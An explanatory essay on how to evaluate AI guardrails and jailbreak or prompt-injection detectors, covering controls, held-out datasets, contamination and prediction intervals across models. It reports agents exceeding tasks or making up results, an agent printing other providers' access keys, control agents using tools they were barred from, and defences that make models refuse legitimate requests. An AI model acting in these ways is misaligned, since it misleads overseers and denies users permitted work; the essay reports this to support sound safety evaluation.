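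In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rule files drawn at random from public projects as the placebo. They ran Claude Code on 58 bug-fixing tasks that it solved only some of the time. It fixed 50.0% of the bugs without rules, and 63.8% with either a carefully chosen set of best-practice rules or the random files. Files for the wrong kind of programming did about as well as files for the right kind (58.6% and 56.9%). Shuffling the sentences in popular rule files also made little difference.

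Zhang and colleagues suggest that the presence of rules, whatever they say, makes an agent work more carefully. Their results cast doubt on claims that a builder's particular wording caused an improvement, but they don't show that content never matters. With 58 tasks, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. The random files also contained real advice, some of which may be useful in any project. In a separate experiment, they removed 18 rules one at a time, and removing "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered the success rate by 20 points. That was the only significant result among the 18, and it would not remain significant after correcting for the number of rules tested.

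A placebo test of an instruction is informative only if the agent reads the placebo. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, describes a tool that tests a new instruction by replaying saved tasks with and without it, and keeps the instruction only if it helps. Giampieri gave the tool 20 useless instructions and it kept none of them. But all 20 were in optional guides that the agent never opened, so the test could not show whether the tool rejects useless instructions that the agent has read.

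A classifier can be tested on inputs with no content, much as a drug is tested against a placebo. Wang and colleagues replaced harmful images with blank ones, harmful recordings with silence, and so on. MultiGuard, a purpose-built guardrail, scored highest of the 15 models at catching jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety measures, but it also flagged 77% of the empty inputs as harmful. A standard check for false positives would have missed this, because MultiGuard let through 96% of ordinary harmless inputs.

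### What users already have

A tool can greatly improve on having no instructions but only slightly improve on current practice. Giampieri's test project had four coding conventions that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, often broke. In one run, the instructions that the tool had written and kept raised the share of successful attempts by 66.7 points compared with no such instructions. But the project's guide for contributors already stated the conventions, and when Giampieri pasted it into the agent's standing instructions, the tool's advantage fell to 11.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 22.5. Pasting in the guide had apparently produced about five-sixths of the gain, though the figures come from separate batches of runs and are only roughly comparable. The tool's instructions did have the advantage of loading only when the agent needed them.

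Current practice for a coding agent may include a sandbox, backups and version control. Where people approve risky actions, current practice also includes the harmful actions they approve by mistake. Dhuri sensibly turned off the agents' permission prompts to isolate the effect of the rules file. A team that keeps the prompts on should not expect the same benefit, because a guardrail adds nothing when it stops an action that a prompt would have stopped.

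### Repeating the control

Because agents' results vary between runs, a single control run can be unusually good or bad. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) studied harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 three times on the same 45 hard programming tasks without changing anything, then changed its settings. The last column shows the total number of tasks that one run passed and another failed, across three comparisons of 45 tasks each.

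| Setting | Tasks passed, of 45 | Outcomes that differed, of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Control, three runs | 36, 35, 35 | 6 among themselves |
| No file-editing tools, run 1 | 36 | 16 from the controls |
| No file-editing tools, run 2 | 37 | 7 from the controls |
| No command line | 34 | 4 from the controls |
| Release a year older | 34 | 12 from the controls |

The two runs without file-editing tools had identical settings, but one differed from the controls more than twice as often as the other. A researcher who had only the run with more differences might have concluded that removing the tools changes which tasks the agent can do. Without the command line, the agent differed from the controls less than the controls differed from one another.

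Testing on more tasks helps, but the runs still need to be repeated. Liu and Han compared two harnesses using a DeepSeek model on 445 tasks. They found a difference of 0.2 points in the first run and 3.4 in the second, which was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Three runs may not be enough either. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. With only three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The paper estimates that telling these agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Larger differences take fewer runs to detect. A builder can estimate the noise by measuring an unchanged setup twice. When Giampieri did this, the two results differed by 3.3 points.

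The control is also the weak point in Zhang and colleagues' finding that rules help at all. Their figure of 50.0% without rules came from one attempt at each task. In another experiment on 58 tasks, they averaged three runs without rules and got 60.3%. Against that figure, two of their seven sets of rules would have scored higher, one would have tied and four would have scored lower. Zhang and colleagues argue that all seven sets beat the control, which would happen by chance only once in 128 times if rules had no effect. But this calculation treats the seven comparisons as independent, when all of them used the same control run. If that run scored unusually low by chance, all seven sets would look better than they were. This problem does not affect the tie between random and chosen rules, because that comparison does not involve the control.

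### When leaving the guardrail out is dangerous

Builders can run a control group on a copy of a database when letting an agent work on the live one would be too risky. Giampieri's tool replays each task in a disposable copy of the repository. Dhuri ran the agents in containers that could reach only the model provider and a mock service. In 7 of 45 runs with the neutral file and no blocking, forbidden requests reached the mock service, where they could do no damage.

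Keeping the parts of a test isolated from one another requires care. Dhuri's setup left access keys for four AI providers where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four, though no agent used another provider's key. In three of the four kinds of test, a script error also left the blocking software on for both the runs with the rules file and the runs with no file, so Dhuri could not tell whether the rules alone would have reduced forbidden requests.

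A control can also fail because it has access to the tools being tested. *Kepler* (2026) describes a system for playing the games in ARC-AGI-3, an AI benchmark. To measure how much their tools helped, its builders ran six control agents that were meant to work without them, but left the tools elsewhere on the same disk. All six agents found the tools and used them, between 92 and 9,148 times each. The builders withdrew their published claim that the tools' net advantage was "roughly zero". They now recommend blocking access to the tools and testing the block before the control runs begin.

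Even a well-isolated copy lacks real users and real data, so an agent may behave differently there. On a live system, a builder can run a code check or classifier in shadow mode, where it records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing, and the existing protections stay in place. This compares the guardrail with current practice without making anyone less safe. The builder can learn which harmful actions get past the existing protections and how many of them the guardrail would have caught, provided somebody also checks a random sample of the actions it would have allowed. Shadow mode cannot show what the agent would have tried next after a block. A written rule cannot be tested this way, because it works only by changing what the agent reads.

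## Test data from the same sources as the development data

A guardrail can beat every sensible baseline on unseen examples and still fail on examples from a new source. Suppose a builder trains a classifier on harmful prompts from a hacking contest and harmless emails from a company archive, holding out a random fifth of each for testing. The classifier could get a perfect score on the held-out data just by checking for a subject line, because every email in it is harmless and every contest prompt is harmful. In use, it would let harmful emails through and block harmless questions. Machine-learning researchers call a feature like the subject line a shortcut.

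*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector for prompt injection, an attack that inserts unauthorized instructions into a model's input. Two types of attack in the builders' dataset came from a small set of templates, so they also tested the detector on attacks whose template parts were absent from the training examples. It caught all of these attacks, but it caught fewer than half of the injections in a public dataset of human-written prompts from the company deepset. A detector trained on deepset's own training examples caught 98.3%.

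### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a tool's score depends on whether its test data comes from the same sources as its development data. The study uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information. The harmless ones include general questions and emails from the energy company Enron.

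Fomin's classifiers are probes, which read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Fomin ran each prompt through a model, recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, and trained a logistic regression on them to predict whether a prompt was malicious.

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been the test set. Each dataset supplies both training and test prompts every time. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) removes a complete dataset from training and tests only on that one:

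LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on D∖Dᵢ, Dᵢ)

D is the whole collection, Dᵢ is the dataset left out, and f is the classifier trained on the rest. The metric can be accuracy or AUC. Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets, so there were 17 rounds.

A probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, where the test dataset is excluded from training. This means the probe ranked about 4 of every 1,000 pairs of malicious and harmless prompts in the wrong order in cross-validation, and about 88 in LODO testing. The official test sets that come with six of the datasets gave an AUC of 0.997, because their prompts have the same sources as the training prompts. Across four models, cross-validation results were 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than LODO results.

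Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor that could benefit from evidence that existing guardrails fail. This commercial interest matters less for the main result, which lowers the scores of Fomin's own classifiers, than for the study's comparison with other products. In that comparison, a detector from deepset caught at least 96% of attacks of each type but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

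Some of the drop in AUC may come from the way Fomin calculated it. The 0.912 figure pools predictions from 17 classifiers, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Fomin reports that the best alarm threshold varied widely from round to round. Users face the same difficulty because they have to choose a threshold before they know how the guardrail scores their own prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a direct test of this problem on another detector, Gate AI. The test sets one threshold at a low false positive rate and then checks whether that threshold still works on datasets left out of training.

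Fomin's accuracy figures for single datasets, all at one fixed threshold, also drop under LODO. They are between 1.2 and 25.4 points lower than on the official test sets, depending on the dataset. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron test emails when its training data included Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. This is probably because most of the other emails in the collection contained attacks, so the probe learned to associate the email format with attacks.

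LODO can still overestimate how well a classifier handles new data, because the left-out dataset may resemble those used for training. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of harmful requests and produce similar activations. When Fomin left them out one at a time, the probe caught 71% of their prompts, but it caught 45% when both were left out. About a tenth of the prompts in the collection, all of them harmless, also had exact copies in another dataset.

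### What the probes had learned

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of the 17 datasets a prompt came from, using the activations. It was right 96.6% of the time when the activations were broken into simpler features, and 89.1% of the time with the raw activations. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right 14% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for those 11, the dataset alone determines the label.

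This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the probes relied on it. Any good text classifier can tell an email from a trivia question. Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, but the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

Datasets with a single label can't be the whole explanation either, because the gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Different definitions of "malicious" could explain part of this gap. If a rude request to ignore earlier instructions is labeled an attack in one dataset but not in another, no classifier can match both sets of labels, and the disagreement will appear in LODO results as a failure to generalize.

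Fomin also tried seven standard repairs, including training the classifier so that its features would not reveal the dataset, and giving small datasets more weight. Another repair deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered the overall result on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions as a control changed it by only 0.02. Deleting the identifying directions also raised accuracy on one dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks, so removing it can make attacks harder to detect. The best repair gained 0.7 points. Fomin did not try every setting, but a builder who finds a gap like this has no standard method for closing it.

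### Tuning against one test set

Test data can also influence a guardrail when its builder uses test scores to choose between versions. Suppose a builder tries 20 versions on the same 100 harmful actions, and each version would catch 80% of such actions in the long run. If the versions' errors are independent, the best version will catch about 87 of the 100 on average, and the extra 7 are due to luck. With 1,000 test actions, the best of 20 would average about 82%. In practice, versions of one guardrail tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the inflation smaller.

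*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and says it also applies to people who only adjust prompts. It recommends stopping tuning, freezing a shortlist of candidates, and using separate examples for the reported score. Fomin's study has a mild form of this problem. For three of the four models, Fomin chose which layer of activations to read by comparing LODO results, so the left-out datasets helped to select the probe. The true gaps for those models are probably slightly larger than reported.

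In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks to measure how much this kind of tuning matters. In each run they drew 30 random settings, such as how fast the model learns. They compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data, scoring both on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated scores, but often by less than other sources of noise, such as how the data was split. The ranking of the models hardly changed as long as all of them were tuned on the test set in the same way.

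Fregonara and colleagues also describe earlier work in which researchers built new test sets for two well-known image collections, following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on one and 11–14% on the other, and the researchers attributed most of the fall to small differences between the old and new images rather than to years of tuning against the old ones. If guardrails behave similarly, their accuracy on new data will usually fall more because the source changed than because their builders reused a test set.

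But guardrail builders often do more than pick one of 30 random settings. They read each missed action and write a rule or training example to catch it. In the extreme case, a keyword list containing every command in the test set would catch all of those commands and might catch no others. Builders also look at several scores, such as false alarms and misses for each type of harm.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a leaderboard method called the Ladder, which limits overfitting by releasing a new score only if it is a significant improvement. The paper also notes that repeated use of a benchmark often does less damage than worst-case theory predicts. But according to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), this approach gives less protection when people see results on many criteria. In part of the range it analyses, the number of test cases needed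 in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A builder who studies a detailed breakdown after every run is therefore likely to need fresh test cases sooner than one who sees only a total score.

### Public prompts and new ones

A test set can also become part of the development data without the builder's knowledge. Most guardrail classifiers start from a language model trained on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published test prompts, a problem called contamination. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), a study from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, looked for signs of contamination in ten guardrails from Meta, Google, Alibaba and others. It gave each guardrail 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study.

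Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only about 6 points. Young suggests that contamination may explain the large drops, and recommends judging guardrails mainly on how well they generalize.

The new set also has a larger share of harmful prompts, with 135 of 145 (93%) compared with 800 of the 1,300 public prompts (62%). A guardrail that rarely blocks anything will therefore have lower accuracy on the new set, even if it blocks the same share of harmful prompts and the same share of harmless prompts in both sets. Young does not report accuracy on the harmful prompts separately for each set, or how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guardrail got right, so the last two columns give the ranges that the published totals allow.

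| Guardrail | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points overall, almost entirely because the new set has a different mix of prompts from the public one. It detected harmful prompts about as often in both sets. Qwen3Guard's accuracy on harmful prompts fell by more than 50 points, so the mix alone does not explain its overall drop.

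The table also shows that a small gap does not mean a guardrail is good. A guardrail that answered at random would have no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B classified only about half of the harmful prompts correctly in either set, and got about a third of the harmless ones wrong. It did outscore Qwen3Guard on the new prompts, but 93% of those prompts are harmful, so false alarms hardly lower the score. The two guardrails with the smallest gaps also made the most errors on harmless prompts.

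Contamination is only one possible reason for Qwen3Guard's drop. The new prompts may be harder, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards kinds of attack that were expected to succeed. Difficulty varies among the public prompts too. Across all ten guardrails, error rates were between 9% and 28% on the categories from JailbreakBench, a 2024 test set, but 57% on a collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. If exposure were the main influence, the older prompts should have been easier, because they had been public for longer.

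Policy may also matter, because some of the new prompts were deliberately close to the line between acceptable and harmful. Young reports high agreement among the people who labelled them, but they could all draw the line in a different place from Alibaba. A prompt that Alibaba's policy allows would then count as a miss. Young states that the study cannot prove contamination. It gives strong evidence that, whatever the reason, a score of 91.0% on public prompts is a poor guide to performance on prompts like the new ones.

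Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) investigated contamination more directly in *Chasing Shadows*. In a controlled experiment on finding security flaws in code, they added 20% of the test data to a model's training data. This raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. They then took a public dataset old enough that it seemed likely to be in the training data of commercial models. They selected 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 pieces of code, gave seven models the first half of each, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced the missing half of any of them, so the researchers found no evidence that the models had memorized the dataset.

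That result is also a reason for caution about the main part of their study, a review of all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Evertz and colleagues looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. Leakage was present in 20 papers and likely in another 27. They called leakage likely when, for example, test data had been online before the model's training ended, which was also true of the dataset that none of the models could complete. The most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact version of a model, which makes a result hard to reproduce but does not inflate it. Perhaps most worrying, the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found in them.

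### Matching the split to the claim

Such problems are much older than guardrails. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define leakage as a false relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They distinguish eight types. Some are simple mistakes, such as having no separate test set or leaving duplicates in both the training and test data. Another is using information that should not be available to the model, as the Epic sepsis model did with antibiotic orders.

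The type of leakage closest to Fomin's findings occurs when training and test cases are related, for instance when both include images of the same patient. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception when the claim is about cases related in the same way, so whether a split is good enough depends on what the builder wants to claim. Fomin's 0.996 would be a fair estimate of a probe's performance on more prompts from the same datasets, but it is a poor estimate of its performance on a company's incoming mail. Kapoor and Narayanan give a medical example of models trained to detect pneumonia on images from one hospital, which did not generalize to another because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently.

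Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list collects reports of errors, so these totals aren't rates. Some of the listed reviews include the number of papers checked, and those found problems in 22 of 30 papers in computer security and 11 of 58 in software engineering. In research on predicting civil wars, correcting the errors removed the apparent advantage of complex models over decades-old statistical ones.

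For guardrails, the main choices of what to keep out of development are these:

| Kept out of development | What the test can detect | What development and test may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Memorized examples, if there are no duplicates | Tasks, templates and sources |
| Whole tasks | Rules that only fit particular tasks | Project, dataset and kinds of failure |
| Whole datasets | Reliance on the quirks of one dataset | Habits common to several datasets |
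| Whole categories of attack | Reliance on having seen similar attacks | Labelling rules and general style |

None of these splits covers attackers who study the guardrail and adapt to it. As Fomin points out, that needs a separate test.

*AgentGuard* split its data by task, setting aside 100 tasks for testing before deriving its 15 rules. Its 642 recorded failures came from only 382 tasks, so if the failures had been split at random, a rule written from one failure could have been tested on another from the same task. Claude Code then ran three times on each test task with the rules and three times without them.

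The agent did something it shouldn't have, such as exceeding its task or making up a result, in 69.0% of runs without the rules and 26.7% with them. The share of runs that succeeded in every respect rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The rules also made the agent refuse or abandon legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which never happened without them. Because the rules came from other tasks, these gains can't be due to instructions that only fit the test tasks. The control group also makes this much better evidence than most builders provide.

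However, all 642 failures, on both sides of the split, came from ABTest, an earlier project by some of the same researchers. ABTest built each task by adding one troublesome step, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction, to otherwise ordinary work. The rules may therefore be partly fitted to the way ABTest creates trouble. Every test run also used the same agent, the same model and the same copy of one software project. The dataset included only tasks that an agent had already failed, so the test does not measure how often the rules would interfere with work that agents normally do well. The reviewers could tell which runs had the rules, and this may have influenced their judgments.

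Splitting by content can also make it hard to tell why a guardrail fails. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a guardrail that compares each input with 100 stored examples. One task was to detect answers that a given passage does not support, and Ronchetti tested only on passages that did not appear in the stored examples. The part of the guardrail that reads activations had an average AUC of 0.99 on short inputs but only 0.56 on long ones, not much better than guessing. Ronchetti attributes the drop to length. But all the stored examples came from one of the collection's six sources, and the long inputs may have come mostly from the others. Length probably matters, since the AUC also fell with length on a separate dataset of harmful content. To measure its effect, Ronchetti would have to compare short and long inputs from the same source.

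*AgentGuard* could run a similar check on its existing data. It could derive rules only from tasks with unsafe requests and missing files, then test them on tasks with ambiguous instructions. This would show whether the rules work on a kind of problem they weren't based on. A test on failures that someone else collected would go further, because it would also change how the tasks were made and who decided what counts as a failure.

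## Results from one project or one model

Most builders test their guardrail in one project and on one model, as *AgentGuard* does, usually because they have no others at hand. Even if such a test has a fair baseline and properly held-out data, the guardrail may do much better or worse when the project, users, model or tasks change.

### Noise and differences between settings

A simple model separates two reasons why a result may not carry over:

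y = μ + u + e

Here y is the effect that a builder measures in one setting, such as a fall of 20 percentage points in the share of runs that end in harm. The average effect over all settings is μ, and u is the difference between the true effect in this setting and that average. The term e is noise from which runs happened to go well. According to *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, this random-effects model is the one researchers use most often to combine studies, treating each study as a setting.

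More runs in one setting reduce e but do not change u. In the invented example below, true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise is calculated by assuming that about 30% of a builder's runs end in harm. The errors are standard deviations.

| Runs with the guardrail, and as many without | Error about the builder's own setting | Error about another setting |
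|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 points | 15.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 14.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 14.2 points |

A hundred times as many runs make the first error ten times smaller but reduce the second by less than 10%. The second error can't fall below 14.1 points (√(10² + 10²)), because it includes the deviations of both the builder's setting and the new one. A builder with 1,000 runs per group would do better to divide them among ten settings, because the average of the ten results would miss the effect in an eleventh setting by about 10.7 points instead of 14.3.

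Testing in several settings also shows how large u, the part of a result specific to its setting, tends to be. Data from a single setting can only estimate the sum of u and μ, the part that carries over, so no amount of it can show how much of the result will carry over.

A prediction interval gives the range in which the result for one new setting should fall. With k settings, an average result m and a standard deviation s between the results, the 95% interval is:

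m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The 1 under the root allows for the new setting's own deviation, and the 1/k allows for uncertainty about the average. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 12.7 for two settings, 4.3 for three and 2.6 for six, so an interval from two settings is usually too wide to be useful. A confidence interval for the average, m ± t × s/√k, reflects only uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks towards zero width as settings are added, while the prediction interval stays wide if the settings really differ.

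*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes a slightly different version that medical researchers use. This version removes the noise from s, so it predicts the true effect rather than the next measured one, and it uses k − 2 degrees of freedom. Both versions assume that effects follow a bell curve across settings.

### From one project to another

Researchers have studied for years whether algorithms trained to predict which code has defects in one project also work on others. *Cross-project defect prediction* describes a 2009 experiment by Zimmermann and four colleagues on 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer and parts of Windows. They trained an algorithm on one system and tested it on another, in 622 combinations. They counted a prediction as successful if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 75%. Only 21 of the 622 combinations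 (3.4%) met that standard.

A predictor trained on one project could fail on a similar one. An algorithm trained on Firefox caught 88% of the faulty parts of Internet Explorer with a precision of 76%, but one trained on Internet Explorer caught only 4% of the faulty parts of Firefox. Both are web browsers, but volunteers and staff around the world developed Firefox openly, while a single company developed Internet Explorer privately. A builder who had tested only the algorithm trained on Firefox would have had good reason to think that a predictor trained on one browser works on another.

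The 3.4% exaggerates how much worse predictions get when moved between projects, because few meet Zimmermann's standard even within one project. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017), in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, replicated 24 published methods on 86 versions of various projects. The best algorithm trained and tested within the same project met the standard for 11 of the 86 versions. The best cross-project methods met it for four, as did a rule that calls everything faulty.

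Herbold and colleagues then lowered the standard to 70% recall and 50% precision. Prediction within a program now succeeded for 19 of the 86 programs, the best cross-project method for about 19, and the trivial rule of calling everything faulty for 18. Moving between projects caused a real loss at the higher standard, and the loss disappeared at the lower one only because neither kind of prediction did much better than the trivial rule. A builder who reports that a tool transfers well should therefore also show that it clearly outperformed a trivial rule in its original setting.

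Software that looks for security flaws in code has the same problem. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports that AI detectors perform well on the datasets they were trained on and much worse on unfamiliar code. It attributes a significant part of the drop to wrong labels, duplicates, unbalanced data and models that can read only a little code at a time. Builders can reduce those faults, so unfamiliar code does not explain all of a measured gap.

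In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrail products in eight domains, such as finance, education and cybersecurity. They collected more than 150 policy documents, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models write examples that break each rule and similar ones that comply with it. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores for five of the products, on a scale of 0 to 100.

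| Guardrail | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 4 | 5.3 (EU AI Act) | 83.5 (cybersecurity) |
| LlamaGuard 3, 8B | 13.8 (code generation) | 81.6 (cybersecurity) |
| WildGuard | 55.0 (code generation) | 86.5 (finance) |
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 63.8 (code generation) | 90.4 (finance) |
| LlamaGuard 3, 1B | 46.0 (education) | 51.8 (cybersecurity) |

LlamaGuard 4 caught 76% of the harmful examples in cybersecurity and 4% of those based on the EU AI Act. Applying the formula above to its average score in each of the eight domains gives a prediction interval of 0 to 100, the whole scale, for a ninth domain. The eight results are therefore almost no help in predicting its score in a new domain. Granite Guardian's scores vary much less, so a buyer could rely on them more.

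Testing in only one domain can make almost any product look better than it is. Fourteen of the 19 guardrails scored highest in cybersecurity, so a builder who tests only there will usually report a score well above what customers in other fields will get.

Similar scores across domains don't show that a guardrail works well. The smaller LlamaGuard 3 scored nearly the same in every domain, but its precision works out to about 50% in each, which is what guessing would produce because half of the examples are harmful. Kang and colleagues cite its higher average score than the larger version's as evidence that small guardrails can outperform large ones, which seems to be a misreading of their own table.

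Some of the low scores may reflect disagreement about what is harmful. Meta based LlamaGuard 4's list of hazards on a standard list from the industry group MLCommons, and a prompt can break a rule derived from European law without matching any hazard on that list. The examples are also synthetic, and some of the researchers work for Virtue AI, a security company. But a bank that has to enforce financial rules has much the same problem whether its guardrail can't detect violations or was built around a different list.

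### A builder who is also the user and the expert

People are part of the setting too. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes how Weber built an exam-grading program with an AI coding assistant, without writing any code by hand. (This is Olaf Zimmermann, not the Thomas Zimmermann of the defect study.) The first version took three working days, and Weber used the program to grade a real exam taken by 27 students.

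Weber's process required a written specification and a test for each change. The assistant ignored this requirement on the fifth day, when only five of 39 code changes had a specification and eight revisions of the screens had no test. The next day Weber added a guard that stopped the assistant from writing directly to the main copy of the code. Of the 27 code changes that followed, 26 had a test and 22 had a specification. This result is typical of those builders report for guardrails, and Weber and colleagues call it anecdotal.

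They also explain why their setting was unusually favourable. Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, a combination they call the triple union. When a report for students passed its tests but was not what a teacher needed, Weber saw this on the screen and had a new version within minutes. Several hundred tests also passed while changes to one exam were appearing in another, and again a person at the screen noticed the fault. In most organizations, a teacher would have to spot such a fault, report it and wait for a developer who might not understand the report.

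A guardrail also benefits from having someone who keeps correcting its rules, and another office that installs it gets the rules but not that person. Weber and colleagues likewise do not expect the size of their gains from fast revision to transfer.

When builders test their own tool, the difficulties they report are stronger evidence than the successes. Checking results delayed the work even though the expert was always available at no charge, so it will probably also delay teams whose expert is busy elsewhere. Similarly, a clinic might look for solvent damage in the most careful workplace because damage found there is probably also present in less careful ones.

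Weber built a second program in the same way in about two working days and saw similar patterns. To judge how much this adds, it helps to divide the deviation u into parts:

u = part due to the people + part due to the project + part due to the model

A second project by the same developer changes only the project. If Weber is unusually good at supervising an assistant, both results benefit equally, and averaging them doesn't reduce that error. Weber and colleagues therefore say that the second project supports their findings within one developer but does not replicate them. They also cite a report by other researchers whose developer was neither a user nor an expert in the subject, so the people differ as well as the project. But both groups used assistants from the same model family, Anthropic's Claude, so neither repeat provides much evidence about how the results depend on the model.

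### Eleven defences on six models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 published defences against jailbreaks on six open models and, as a baseline, ran each model with no defence. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer was a refusal. Eight of the 11 defences made at least one model refuse a smaller share of unsafe requests than it did with no defence, although some of the drops were small enough to be noise.

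Two of the defences are useful to compare. PriorityGoal adds a long prompt that tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. Self-Defend has the model consider whether a request is harmful before answering. The table ranks the models by how safe they are without a defence, starting with the safest, and all changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Unsafe requests accepted, no defence | Change with PriorityGoal | Change with Self-Defend | Change in safe requests refused with Self-Defend |
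|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | +18.1 | −6.0 | +12.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | +0.4 | −11.1 | +46.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | +3.6 | −14.5 | +44.4 |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite | 18.1% | −10.6 | −9.6 | +14.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | −17.5 | −27.0 | +80.4 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 31.5% | −24.0 | −29.5 | +33.6 |

A builder who tested PriorityGoal only on Phi would have reported that it removes three-quarters of unsafe answers (95% interval for the change of about −31 to −17 points). One who tested it only on Llama would have found that it more than triples them (+11 to +25 points). Both results are statistically significant, and both are probably correct for their model. Builders who used only DeepSeek or Mistral would have agreed with the first conclusion, and those who used only Gemma or Qwen would have found no clear effect.

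Over the six models, the average change is −5.0 points and the standard deviation is 15.4. The prediction interval for a seventh model is therefore:

−5.0 ± 2.57 × 15.4 × √(1 + 1/6) = −5.0 ± 42.7

The range to expect on a new model runs from −48 to +38 points. The medical version of the formula, which removes the noise, gives −50 to +40. The range is this wide because the models differ. Noise accounts for only about 5% of the variance between the six results, so an unlimited number of prompts would move each end by about a point. The confidence interval for the average runs from −21 to +11, which readers could easily mistake for the range to expect on a new model.

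The lower end should not be taken literally, because the interval assumes a bell curve, which allows impossible reductions. PriorityGoal can't reduce unsafe answers by 48 points on a model that gives them only 20% of the time. The 95% is also an average over many analyses, and any one interval built from six results may cover much more or much less than 95%. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* urges caution for this reason.

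*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes also reporting the expected share of comparable settings with a benefit or a harm. If the true effects of PriorityGoal follow a bell curve with the average and spread found here, PriorityGoal would increase unsafe answers on about 37% of similar models, and by more than 10 points on about 16%. A team choosing a defence may find these figures easier to use than the prediction interval.

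In the PriorityGoal column, the defence helped the three models that were least safe without it and either had no effect on the others or made them worse. If this pattern is real, a builder could predict the effect on a new model by quickly testing it without the defence, and the interval would be narrower. But six models is a small sample, and part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a model that accepts only 7.5% of unsafe requests has much more room to get worse than to improve.

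Another possible explanation is that PriorityGoal's long prompt confuses some models so badly that they stop following any instructions, including the instruction to be safe. With that prompt, Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 81% to 8% and Qwen's from 80% to 2%, while Mistral's fell only from 55% to 48%.

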